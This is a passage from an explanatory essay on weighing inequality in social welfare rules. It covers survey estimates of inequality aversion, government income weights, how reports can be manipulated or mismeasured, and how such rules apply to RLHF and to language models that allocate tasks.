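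The usable sample in England was 244 people, and the median was 10.95. This sounds like an extreme view, but the weight depends on the ratio between the two groups' health as well as on γ:

(74 ÷ 62)^10.95 ≈ 6.9.

A year of health for the poorest fifth therefore counts about seven times as much as a year for the richest fifth. The Kolm–Pollak form gives almost the same weight, 6.2, with a parameter of only 0.15.

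The effect of the ratio is clearest in an Australian survey. *Aversion to income, ethnic, and geographic related health inequality* (Boujaoude, Dalziel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,105 adults about three gaps in life expectancy.

| Groups | Life expectancy | Median γ | Weight of the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest and richest fifth | 80 and 85 | 27.16 | 5.2 |
| Indigenous and non-Indigenous | 74 and 82 | 17.73 | 6.2 |
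| Rural areas and major cities | 79 and 83 | 31.70 | 4.8 |

The highest γ corresponds to the lowest weight. In all three cases, the median respondent fell into the same category, the strongest form of priority short of maximin. The parameters differ because producing a similar weight across a narrower gap requires a larger exponent.

For the same reason, we can't transfer a parameter from health to wellbeing. The next table includes a survey of 165 people in Uganda by Yang, Katumba and colleagues (2022), *Incorporating Concern for Health Equity Into Resource Allocation Decisions*, and a Dutch survey by Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*. The last column shows the result of applying each γ to people at levels 2 and 8.

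| Survey | Subject | Median γ | Weight of the worse off in the survey | Weight of a person at 2 relative to one at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2025 | Life satisfaction | 0.48 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands, 2025 | Healthy years | 5.36 | 2.6 | about 1,700 |
| England | Healthy years | 10.95 | 6.9 | about 3.9 million |
| Uganda | Health | 14.70 | about 6 | about 700 million |

The weights within the surveys differ much less than the parameters. It would be absurd to infer from the English survey that its respondents would let millions of people at level 8 each lose a unit of wellbeing so that one person at level 2 can gain one unit.

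Even health studies that use the same groups are hard to compare, because small differences in answers can change γ greatly. The median English respondent switched programmes when B's benefit to the poor fell from four years to three, and the median Dutch respondent switched one question earlier. That difference roughly doubles γ, from 5.36 to 10.95. Researchers report medians instead of means because the next category is maximin, where γ is infinite.

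Researchers also differ in how many answers they discard. In the Netherlands, 1,101 people completed the survey, but Robson and colleagues used only 472 of their responses in the main analysis, after checking whether people understood the graphs, answered consistently and took enough time. Among the least reliable respondents, 19.8 per cent chose programme B every time, compared with 4.9 per cent among the most reliable. The excluded respondents tended to be older, poorer and less educated, so screening out careless answers can also remove the views of the people whom priority is supposed to help.

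Respondents who always choose B are levelling down in the last question, which no rule that satisfies the Pareto principle can recommend. There, B adds only two years for the poor, compared with three under A, so both groups are worse off under B. Researchers classified 14 per cent of respondents as egalitarians of this kind in the main Dutch sample, 27 per cent in England and 42 per cent in Australia's income question.

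Labelling the groups as rich and poor might make people favour the sicker group because it is also poorer. The Dutch survey tested this by asking the same questions first about unnamed groups and then about income groups. The median was 5.36 both times. About half of respondents gave the same answer in both versions, while 31 per cent favoured the poor more when they saw the labels and 18 per cent favoured them less.

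The choice of γ can change real decisions. Robson and colleagues apply their English estimate to two ways of reminding people to attend bowel cancer screening. Reminding everyone gains 4,000 quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 people, compared with 3,850 for a programme aimed at poorer people. The targeted programme is better when γ is above about 8, as it is with the English median of 10.95 but not with the Dutch median of 5.36.

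### Respondents who reject Pigou–Dalton

These surveys estimate how much priority people want by assuming that a priority rule, or something like it, describes their views. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, review tests of the underlying principles and conclude that many people don't accept them.

The economists Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell asked 620 students in Germany, Sweden, Britain and Israel which of two lists of incomes would make a community better off:

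- A: (1, 4, 7, 10, 13)
- B: (1, 5, 6, 10, 13)

B results from moving one unit from the third person to the second, so anyone who applies Pigou–Dalton to incomes must prefer B. Only 47 per cent of the students agreed with the principle when they saw numbers like these, and only 33 per cent agreed when they read it stated in words. In a later laboratory experiment, people's choices followed the principle about 60 per cent of the time.

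Rejecting B isn't necessarily a mistake. The transfer brings the second and third people closer together but leaves the poorest person further behind the second. Students who focused on the poorest person may have thought that the wider gap made that person's life worse. If so, they could still accept Pigou–Dalton for wellbeing. Or they may have judged the transfer by its effect on the overall pattern of incomes, which would violate separability. Nearly everyone approved of a transfer from the richest person to the poorest.

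The wording of a question also affects how much redistribution people support. The economists Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo put two kinds of question to a representative sample of Finns. The first, a leaky-bucket question, asked whether they would tax people with more than €3,300 a month to help people with less than €800 if only €25 of every €100 reached the recipients. Most people said no, even in a version with a much smaller leak, which implies a γ for income below 0.5. The second asked them to choose between outcomes of wage negotiations, one of which had lower average pay but smaller pay differences. Most people chose the more equal outcome, even in versions where that choice implied a γ above 3.

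Schokkaert and Tarroux discuss several explanations. The tax question starts from an unequal situation and the wage question from a more equal one, so a preference for the status quo would make the answers differ. Respondents may also dislike taxing people's effort or distrust the government with the money. Many surveys have found that people object less to income differences that result from effort than to those that result from luck. No single γ can represent such a view, because a social welfare function depends only on how well off people are, not on how they got there.

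A survey also can't show that a value of γ is right. Layard and Oparina say the choice is an ethical question with no scientific answer, and argue that public opinion matters for political decisions. That gives a government a reason to find out the median view, but a utilitarian who thinks γ should be 0 can accept the survey results and still argue that the median respondent is mistaken.

### Small stakes and large stakes

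Another way to choose γ is to work out what our judgement about a simple case implies. Suppose two people are both at level 1,000, and a policy would lower one of them by 10 and raise the other by 11. Someone with a mild dislike of inequality might reject this policy. In the power family, rejecting it requires γ to be at least about 9.1. But if γ is that high and one person falls from 1,000 to 915, no gain to the other person can make up for it, even a rise to a billion.

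This happens because g approaches a ceiling when γ is above 1, which limits how much any gain can add to the score. At γ = 2, one person's fall from 8 to 4 outweighs any gain to another person who starts at 8. At the English figure of γ = 10.95, if two people can each expect 74 healthy years, a loss of five years for one outweighs any number of extra years for the other.

Choosing a different concave function doesn't solve the problem if we would reject the exchange of 10 for 11 at every level:

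1. Rejecting it means that the average slope of g over the next 11 units is less than 10/11 of its average slope over the previous 10.
2. Because g only gets flatter, its slope must shrink to less than 10/11 of its earlier value every 21 units.
3. These shrinking slopes have a finite sum. Everything above 1,000 can add at most 231 times the slope at 1,000, while a fall of 168 units costs at least 240 times that slope.

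A loss of 168 for one person therefore outweighs any gain for the other. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin made a similar argument about attitudes to risk. The philosophers Jacob Nebel and Orri Stefánsson call cases like this *calibration dilemmas*.

A prioritarian can avoid the extreme conclusion by accepting the original exchange. At γ = 0.48, a gain of 10.05 makes up for a loss of 10 at level 1,000. But then the rule is almost the same as the sum rule whenever the stakes are small compared with people's levels. Alternatively, we could use rank weights, such as 2 for the worse-off person and 1 for the better-off. We would then reject the exchange of 10 for 11 and accept any gain of more than twice the loss, however large the stakes, but rank weights bring back the objection about ancient Egyptians.

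Utilitarians face the same dilemma if they explain their dislike of small income differences by the diminishing marginal utility of income. They too use a concave function of income, which has to flatten quickly for small differences to matter much.

### Weights on income

Governments that give more weight to poor people's gains usually weight income rather than wellbeing, which a utilitarian also has reason to do. If wellbeing is the logarithm of income, a utilitarian gives an extra dollar four times as much weight when it goes to someone on $10,000 as when it goes to someone on $40,000. A prioritarian adds a further weight because the person on $10,000 is worse off. With zero wellbeing set at an income of $1,000, the UK survey's γ of 0.48 raises the total from four times to about five times. With zero set at $5,000, the total is about 6.8 times.

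We therefore can't tell from an income weight whether a government follows utilitarianism or a priority rule unless we know its reason for the weight.

In the UK, civil servants assess spending proposals with guidance known as the Green Book. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) allows them to multiply a group's costs and benefits by

(national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3,

after adjusting incomes for household size. The benefits of a group on half the median income count 2.46 times, and those of a group on twice the median count 0.41 times. Suppose a proposal gives £1 million to the first group and costs the second £2 million. Without weights, it loses £1 million. With weights, it gains about £1.6 million. Analysts who use the weights must show both results.

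The Treasury's reason is utilitarian, since the exponent of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly the marginal utility of income falls, drawn from a review of international evidence. The Green Book's measure of life satisfaction also follows the sum rule. It counts a one-point rise for one person for one year as one *WELLBY*, whether the person starts at 2 or at 8. Raising 1,500 people from 8 to 9 is therefore better in WELLBYs than raising 1,000 people from 2 to 3, but Layard and Oparina's weights would reverse that ranking.

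The Green Book also discounts future benefits, partly because people in the future may be richer, in which case an extra pound would do less for them than for people today. For this purpose, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes an exponent of 1.0, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.3 used to compare people alive today. A pound for someone with twice today's typical income is weighted at 0.41 if that person lives today, but at 0.5 if they live in a future where everyone is that rich.

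In June 2026 an independent review for the Treasury proposed a single value. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommend 1.25 for both purposes. They calculate the basic discount rate as

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% = 2.375%,

where 0.5 per cent is the discount for time itself and 1.5 per cent is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person. After adjusting for rare disasters, evidence from financial markets and the risks of public projects, they arrive at 3 per cent for most projects over the first 30 years. The change would barely affect the weights on income today, since half the median income would count 2.38 times instead of 2.46. It has more effect on the future. At 1.5 per cent growth, consumption doubles in about 47 years, and an extra pound at that point would count 0.42 instead of 0.5, before any other discounting.

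Freeman and Groom also recommend using weights rather than a special discount rate when the government wants to favour poorer places. The Treasury can decide whether to adopt any of their recommendations. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* notes that the 2026 edition adds no major new guidance on distribution between groups and places.

### Circular A-4 in the United States

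The US government briefly had a similar policy. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, to let agencies weight costs and benefits by income with an exponent of 1.4. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which has no such weights.

With an exponent of 1.4, a dollar for someone on half the median income counts about seven times as much as a dollar for someone on twice the median. A regulation could therefore pass the weighted test even if it costs richer people $2 million and gives poorer people $1 million. Economists often object that taxes and benefits are a better way to redistribute. If a cash transfer lost 30 per cent of its value before reaching recipients, the same $2 million would give poorer people $1.4 million.

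Supporters of weights can reply that this comparison matters only if the transfer would take place, and a regulator has no power to make it. Leaving out the weights isn't neutral. If a dollar adds seven times as much wellbeing for the poorer person, counting dollars equally gives each unit of the richer person's wellbeing seven times the weight.

Income weights need more care when a policy saves lives, because US agencies generally put the same value on reducing anyone's risk of death, even though poorer people can afford to pay less for safety. Suppose an agency values a small reduction in risk at $100 for everyone, while someone on half the median income would pay $50 for it and someone on twice the median would pay $200. Weighting what each person would pay gives about $132 for the poorer person and $76 for the richer. Weighting the common value of $100 instead gives $264 and $38, which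 adjusts for income twice, since using a common value is already an adjustment for income.

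## What each rule rewards when wellbeing figures are manipulated or mismeasured

So far we have assumed that the wellbeing figures are correct. But people who want help may misreport how well off they are, officials can choose whom to help or where to put the zero point, and every survey contains errors. The harm this does depends on how far one person's figure can move the score.

### How far one figure moves the score

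Suppose Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve have wellbeing of 4, 6, 9, 12 and 20. Under the sum rule, a small error in anyone's figure changes the score by the same amount. Under a priority rule from the power family, the error counts w^(−γ) times, where w is the person's level. To compare the rules, we can convert the scores into equally distributed equivalents. With n people and an equivalent of e, each small unit of error for a person at level w moves the equivalent by

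(1/n) × (e/w)^γ.

The table applies this to the five people, with rank weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Person | Level | Sum | Priority, γ = 1 | Priority, γ = 3 | Rank-weighted | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Cal | 9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Dee | 12 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Eve | 20 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0 |

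Under maximin, only Ann's figure matters, unless someone else's falls below hers. At γ = 3, the priority rule is already nearly as sensitive to Ann's figure as maximin is.

The headcount changes only when a figure crosses the threshold. If the threshold is 10, overstating Cal's level by 1 adds one person to the count, while overstating Ann's by 5 adds nothing.

### What a false report can win

Suppose an agency can help one of the five. The help would raise Ann from 4 to 5, Ben from 6 to 9, Cal from 9 to 10, Dee from 12 to 16 and Eve from 20 to 25. Dee is willing to lie about her level or her gain, and the others are honest. The priority rule in this table uses γ = 1.

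| Rule | Who gets help if everyone is honest | Lies that would work for Dee |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Eve | Claim a gain of more than 5 |
| Priority | Ben | Report a level below 8, or claim a gain of more than 6 |
| Rank-weighted | Ben | Report a level below 7, or claim a gain of more than 6 |
| Headcount | Cal | Report a level from 6 to just under 10, which ties her with Cal |
| Maximin or leximin | Ann | Report a level below 4 |

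These incentives follow from the formulas. How many real claimants would act on them is a separate question.

Under the sum rule, Dee can't get the help by pretending to be badly off, only by exaggerating how much it would benefit her. Under the priority rule either lie can work, but how much the help would benefit her still matters. If it would add only 1 to her wellbeing instead of 4, she would have to report a level below 2 to get it.

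Maximin rewards understatement most. Any report below 4 wins the help, even if that help would raise wellbeing by only 0.01, and Dee could then keep claiming help, just as someone who is truly worst off could. If Ann learns that Dee has reported 3, her best reply is to report 2, so the help goes to whoever is most willing to understate their wellbeing.

The headcount can instead reward people for overstating their wellbeing. Ann can't get from 4 to the threshold of 10 even with help, so the agency passes her over. To have a chance of help, she would have to claim to be at 9.

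### Choosing the zero point or the threshold

Officials can redirect the help even if every report is honest. As the comparability results showed, a power-family rule depends on where zero is. An official who wants a particular person to win can add the same constant to everyone's figure. With γ = 1, the results are:

| Constant added to every figure | Who gets help |
|---|---|
| Between −4 and −3 | Ann |
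| Between −3 and 12 | Ben |
| Between 12 and 20 | Dee |
| Above 20 | Eve |

Under the headcount, an official can pick any of the five by choosing the threshold. A threshold of 5 selects Ann, 9 selects Ben, 10 selects Cal, 16 selects Dee and 25 selects Eve.

Adding the same constant to every wellbeing level doesn't change whom the sum rule or maximin selects. But replacing every level with its square root changes the sum rule's choice from Eve to Ben, while maximin still selects Ann. An agency can limit this kind of manipulation by fixing its scale and threshold before it knows who will apply.

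### Pupils near the pass mark in Chicago

Schools provide a real case of effort moving towards a threshold. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US law that took effect in 2002, judged schools by a headcount of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. A teacher whose school needs more passes has little reason to spend time on pupils far below the standard or safely above it.

*Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) studied Chicago's schools after this law and a similar local reform in 1996. The least advantaged pupils did not score higher in maths or reading. The published version (2010) reports noteworthy gains for pupils in the middle. Its comparisons of grades and years with different standards suggest that teachers shifted their attention when the standard moved. In slides from 2012, Neal and Schanzenbach quote a press account from inside a school: "We were told to cross off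 the kids who would never pass."

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Study Finds No 'Educational Triage' Driven by NCLB* (Viadero, 2007) describes Matthew Springer's research on 300,000 pupils in a western state, which challenges the claim that schools favoured pupils near the pass mark at others' expense. The Chicago results are therefore good evidence that a headcount can redirect effort, but not that it always does.

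### Why the lowest reading is usually wrong

Measurement errors can mislead an agency even when nobody manipulates the figures. Suppose 100 people are all at level 7, and a survey measures each of them with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Each reading has only a 0.6 per cent chance of being more than 2.5 units too low, but the chance that at least one of the 100 is that low is about 46 per cent. On average, the lowest reading is 2.5 units below the true level, so maximin scores this equal population at about 4.5. An agency following maximin then directs help to the person with the lowest reading, who is no worse off than anyone else.

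The gap grows with the number of people surveyed:

| People surveyed | Average gap between the lowest reading and the truth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

A large town will look worse than a small one under maximin, even if everyone in both lives equally well. An official could also survey 100 people instead of 1,000 to raise the measured minimum by 0.7 units.

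Even a person who is truly worse off than everyone else often won't have the lowest reading. If one of the 100 people is truly one unit below the rest, that person has the lowest reading only about 8 per cent of the time. With a gap of two units, this rises to about 32 per cent.

Errors mostly cancel in the mean, which is typically off by only 0.1 in this example. A priority rule falls in between. Its equivalent is too low by roughly γ/(2 × 7), or 0.07 at γ = 1 and 0.21 at γ = 3, and this bias doesn't grow with the population.

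However, the sum rule loses much of this advantage when an agency uses it to choose individual recipients. If 100 people would all gain equally and the agency measures each gain with the same kind of error, the largest measured gain is on average 2.5 units too high. An agency that helps the person with the largest measured gain is then also choosing by measurement error.

### Protecting people's privacy

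The minimum's sensitivity also makes people's data harder to protect. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical standard that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Agencies usually meet it by adding random noise, and the more one person's data can change the result, the more noise they need.

Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, design methods for distributing aid that protect people's privacy, with everyone's wellbeing measured between 0 and 1. They chose the sum rule as their objective partly because one person at 0 brings both the minimum and the product of everyone's wellbeing down to 0. With 10,000 people, one person can change the mean by at most 0.0001 but the minimum by up to 1. If an agency adds noise to protect privacy and scales it to the largest change one person can make, the minimum needs 10,000 times as much noise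 as the mean.

This is a reason to start with the sum rule, but it doesn't prove that private maximin is impossible. Jacobsen and Kohli leave the other objectives to future work. It also doesn't count against every priority rule. If wellbeing is between 0 and 1, so is its square root, and the most one person can change the average square root is no more than the most they can change the mean. The difficulty begins at γ = 1, where g falls without limit as wellbeing approaches zero.

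Privacy doesn't ensure honest reporting, either. In Jacobsen and Kohli's framework, a person's data can completely change what that person receives, even if it has little effect on what others receive.

### When honesty is the best policy

Whether people can gain by lying also depends on what the agency asks them. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by lying, whatever the others report. Leximin is strategyproof in some assignment problems.

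Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah (2018), in *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, worked with a large Californian school district that had to share unused classrooms among charter schools. Each school states how many classrooms it needs and which sites it would accept, and it benefits only if it gets all the classrooms it needs at one of those sites. Kurokawa and colleagues apply leximin to the schools' chances of getting their classrooms in a lottery, and prove that no group of schools can lie so that every member benefits.

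Maximising the number of classrooms in use can reward a school for overstating its need. Suppose a site has four classrooms, and one school needs three and another needs two. If both report truthfully, the first school gets its three, but the second can win by claiming to need all four.

Leximin is safe here because a school's level is its chance of success, which the district calculates, so the school can't declare a lower level as Dee did. But a school can still help another by overstating its needs. In an example with nine schools, one school does this and raises another's chance of success from 1/2 to 5/8, while its own chance stays the same.

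A similar result holds for dividing items that each person either wants or doesn't want. Brandl, Suksompong and Teh explain in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (2026) that leximin, every priority rule and the rule that maximises the product of people's values select the same divisions in this setting. With suitable tie-breaking, this common rule is strategyproof if it leaves unwanted items unassigned.

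To see why that condition matters, suppose Maya wants items 1 to 4 and Tom wants items 3 to 8. Leximin gives each of them four items. If Tom pretends to want only items 3 and 4, he gets those two and nobody gets items 5 to 8. But if someone had to take the leftovers, Tom might get them too and end up with six items he wants.

Leximin is harder to protect from manipulation when people rank their options. In Uruguay, members of housing cooperatives rank the flats in a new building, and many cooperatives want to avoid giving any family a flat it ranks very low. *Rawlsian Assignments* (Demeulemeester and Pereyra, 2026) proves that with three or more families, no rule that always minimises the worst rank can satisfy even a weak truthfulness condition. The condition requires that when a family swaps two neighbouring flats in its ranking, its chance of getting any flat ranked above those two stays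 the same.

Suppose two families rank three flats a, b, c, and a third ranks them a, c, b. A rule that avoids giving anyone their last choice must give flat c to the third family. If that family instead submits the same ranking as the others, an impartial rule gives it a one-third chance of each flat. Lying makes sense if the family likes flat a much more than the other two.

The families may still prefer a rule that they can manipulate. Demeulemeester and Pereyra used preference data from 24 cooperatives to compare their lottery with a standard alternative. At least one family risked getting its last choice in 22 of the cooperatives under the alternative, and in three under their lottery. They also show that in a random market with 1,000 people, the expected worst rank under their lottery is at most 9. *The cost of strategy-proofness in school choice* (2022) conjectures that no strategyproof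 rule can bring it below half the number of participants, which is 500 here, but nobody has proved this.

### What payments can and can't fix

Payments can give people a reason to report honestly under the sum rule. Suppose ten workers must complete ten tasks, and only they know how long each task would take them. An agency can give each task to the worker who reports the shortest time and pay that worker according to the second-shortest time. A worker who overstates a time risks losing a profitable task, and one who understates it risks winning an unprofitable task. When workers report honestly, this assignment minimises the total time worked.

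It can also overload one worker. If Maya needs 0.99 hours per task and everyone else needs one hour, Maya gets all ten tasks and works 9.9 hours. Sharing the tasks would limit everyone to one hour.

Other payment schemes can't guarantee much better. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) proves that with n workers, no strategyproof scheme without randomness can guarantee that the largest workload is less than n times the smallest possible. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) proves that schemes with randomness can't guarantee a factor below (n + 1)/2. For ten workers, the limits are 10 and 5.5. Both theorems concern the worst case, and they count hours worked but not payments, which also affect the workers' wellbeing.

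### Remedies

Capping the weights limits how much people can influence the result by lying. Suppose that in the five-person example, the priority rule with γ = 1 gives people below level 6 the same weight as people at level 6. If Dee reports a level of 1, her claimed gain of 4 adds 0.67 to the score instead of 1.61. She still wins, because Ben's gain adds only 0.41, but she could no longer beat someone with a much larger gain by reporting an even lower level. The drawback is that someone truly at level 1 gets no more priority than someone at level 6.

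Citizens' assemblies use a related remedy. Organisers select members by lottery from volunteers, subject to quotas for traits such as age and education. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that if leximin sets the volunteers' chances, a person can make their own selection certain by claiming the right traits. Leximin raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest, and unlike a charter school that asks for the wrong classrooms, the liar gives up nothing. Minimising the highest chance instead prevents this but often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan therefore minimise

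highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance.

In data from real assemblies, this method performs nearly as well as leximin on fairness and the other method on resistance to lying. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes choosing at random among all panels that meet the quotas, and proves that this also resists false claims about traits.

Averaging over the lowest group reduces noise only if the agency chooses the group independently of the readings. Among 100 equally well-off people, the ten lowest readings are on average about 1.7 standard deviations too low, because the agency picked them for being low. If it averages over everyone in a district, the errors mostly cancel.

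Jacobsen and Kohli analyse a version of this in which aid goes to everyone in the districts with the largest shares of badly off people. One false report in a district of 1,000 changes that share by only 0.1 percentage points, so a person gains little by lying. But badly off people in prosperous districts get nothing, and residents could still agree to lie together.

Audits work best when an agency can check facts such as income, and they can't establish how satisfied someone is with her life. If a successful lie is worth V and the agency checks a share p of claims, deterring the lie requires taking V back from anyone caught and adding a fine of more than V(1 − p)/p. That fine is 19 times V if the agency checks 5 per cent of claims, and 4 times V if it checks 20 per cent. Few people who need help could pay it. Under maximin, the agency can largely avoid such fines by checking the lowest report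 first and moving up until one proves true. In the example, it would find that Dee's claim to be at 3 is false and then confirm that Ann is at 4.

Objective indicators, such as income or diagnosed illness, are harder to fake than reported satisfaction, but they can miss hardship that leaves no record. They also don't stop officials from concentrating on whatever the rule rewards. Chicago's schools used test scores rather than pupils' reports of their own wellbeing, and the gains still went to pupils in the middle. Scoring schools on every pupil's progress would remove the extra reward for getting a pupil over the pass mark. How much teachers gained by helping the pupils furthest behind would then depend on how each pupil's progress was weighted.

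## The rules as objectives for language models and other AI systems

Developers who train AI systems also have to weigh people's interests against each other, even if they never write down a rule for it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn much of their behaviour from people's judgements about which of two responses is better. When these people disagree, the training method determines how much influence each of them has.

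### What pooled preferences maximise

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Labellers compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In the standard formula, a labeller chooses response A over response B with probability

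1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is A's score minus B's. The probability is 50 per cent at d = 0, 73 per cent at d = 1 and 95 per cent at d = 3.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if developers pool several groups' labels, the best-fitting reward model predicts the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as an implicit aggregation rule.

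That rule can disagree with the utilitarian sum. Suppose 80 labellers slightly prefer A, with d = 1, and 20 strongly prefer B, with d = −6. If these differences measure wellbeing, the utilitarian sum favours B by 120 to 80. But the 80 choose A 73 per cent of the time and the 20 almost never do, so A wins about 59 per cent of the pooled comparisons and gets the higher score. The strength of the 20 labellers' preference has a limited effect on the score because they can't choose B more than 100 per cent of the time.

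*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. The proof assumes that everyone's preferences depend linearly on the same features of a response, and that users make the same mix of requests as in training. Under these assumptions, pooled training affects people's expected welfare exactly as if the model picked a labeller at random for each request and copied that person's choice.

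### Choosing a principle behind the veil

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed asking which principles people would choose for AI behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tried this in five online studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in fields of unequal density, and chose one of two instructions for an AI assistant: collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields, or help the players who started out worst off. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

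Choosing behind the veil multiplied the odds of helping the worst off by 9.3 in the first study and by 2.2 to 4.5 in the next three. The fifth study replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect. The researchers also gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the worst off behind the veil did so again when it was against their interest, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. References to fairness predicted choices behind the veil much better than attitudes to risk did.

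Weidinger and colleagues call the second instruction "prioritarian" but define it as maximising the lowest outcome, which is maximin. Participants had no option between maximin and maximising the total, such as the guaranteed floor that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred. The studies therefore support more concern for the worst off, but don't show that people would accept maximin when it leaves everyone else much worse off.

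### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues turned maximin into a training method:

1. Assign each labeller to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, refit each reward model to its own group, and repeat until the groups settle.
2. Find the group whose reward model gives the language model's current responses the lowest average score.
3. Train the language model a little further on that group's reward model, then return to step 2.

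In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of labellers with different tastes. The table shows how often a pooled reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained language model to the original.

| Training | Choices predicted: majority | Choices predicted: minority | Win rate: majority | Win rate: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
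| Pooled, equal groups | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Maximin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, the pooled model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. Maximin helped the minority with no visible loss to the majority, but the win rates come from only 50 prompts, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

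The second step compares score levels across reward models, but preference labels don't make those levels comparable. Adding 10 to every score from one group's reward model changes none of the preferences it predicts, but can change which group appears worst off.

Maximin also can't protect a group whose preferences the reward model has failed to learn. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that a minority needs to make up roughly 20 per cent of the data before maximin brings it close to parity with the majority. The paper proposes a method that learns the traits groups have in common, so that data from the majority can help the model learn the minority's preferences.

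Most of this work protects groups rather than individuals. *APPA* (2026), for instance, averages scores within each group and reports the lowest average. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines a sufficiency test that a decision rule passes if every group's expected utility is above a threshold. A group with half its members at 1 and half at 9 averages 5, so it looks better off than a group in which everyone is at 4, even though half its members are worse off than anyone in the other group.

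Researchers have tried other rules too. *GTAlign* (2025) compares rewards based on the sum and the product of a user's score and a score for the model itself, and finds that the product does best on its measure of social welfare. *LEMUR* (2026) uses rank weights to check how well a simulated robot serves two teachers with different preferences, but not to train the robot.

### Language models that hand out work

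A model can also follow a rule that nobody deliberately gave it. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models each assign work to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. There were 63 simulations, each with 50 maths or factual questions to assign. A recipient's "welfare" was the number of questions it received. Fairness was one minus the Gini index of those numbers, and efficiency was correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. The overall score was fairness times efficiency.

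| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (5th) | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (13th) | 0.525 | 48.2 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (19th) | 0.444 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5-High (20th) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Always the recipient with fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
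| Only recipients with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

The other models were DeepSeek-V3.1 and R1, Kimi K2, Hunyuan-TurboS, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5-chat, o3, o4-mini, GLM-4.5, Claude Opus 4, two versions of Qwen3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only five of the 20 models beat random assignment, and none beat either of the simple rules in the last two rows.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean utilitarian. All of them distributed work less equally than random assignment, but none exceeded an efficiency of 70, while an allocator designed only to maximize output could have reached about 122. GPT-5-High was both less fair and less efficient than DeepSeek-V3. One reason is that the low-scoring models relied more on the recipients' initial ratings than on their actual results.

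The word "utilitarian" is also misleading here, because the models favoured output, which benefits nobody in the simulation. The sum rule adds up the recipients' welfare, which in this benchmark means the number of tasks they receive. Giving work to poor performers doesn't lower that total and can raise it, because a failed task goes to another recipient.

The benchmark's overall score isn't one of the standard rules either, because it multiplies equality in one quantity by the efficiency of producing another. Multiplying mean wellbeing by one minus the Gini index of wellbeing would give the equally distributed equivalent under the Gini weights, which for P1 (1, 4, 9, 10) is 6 × ⅔ = 4.

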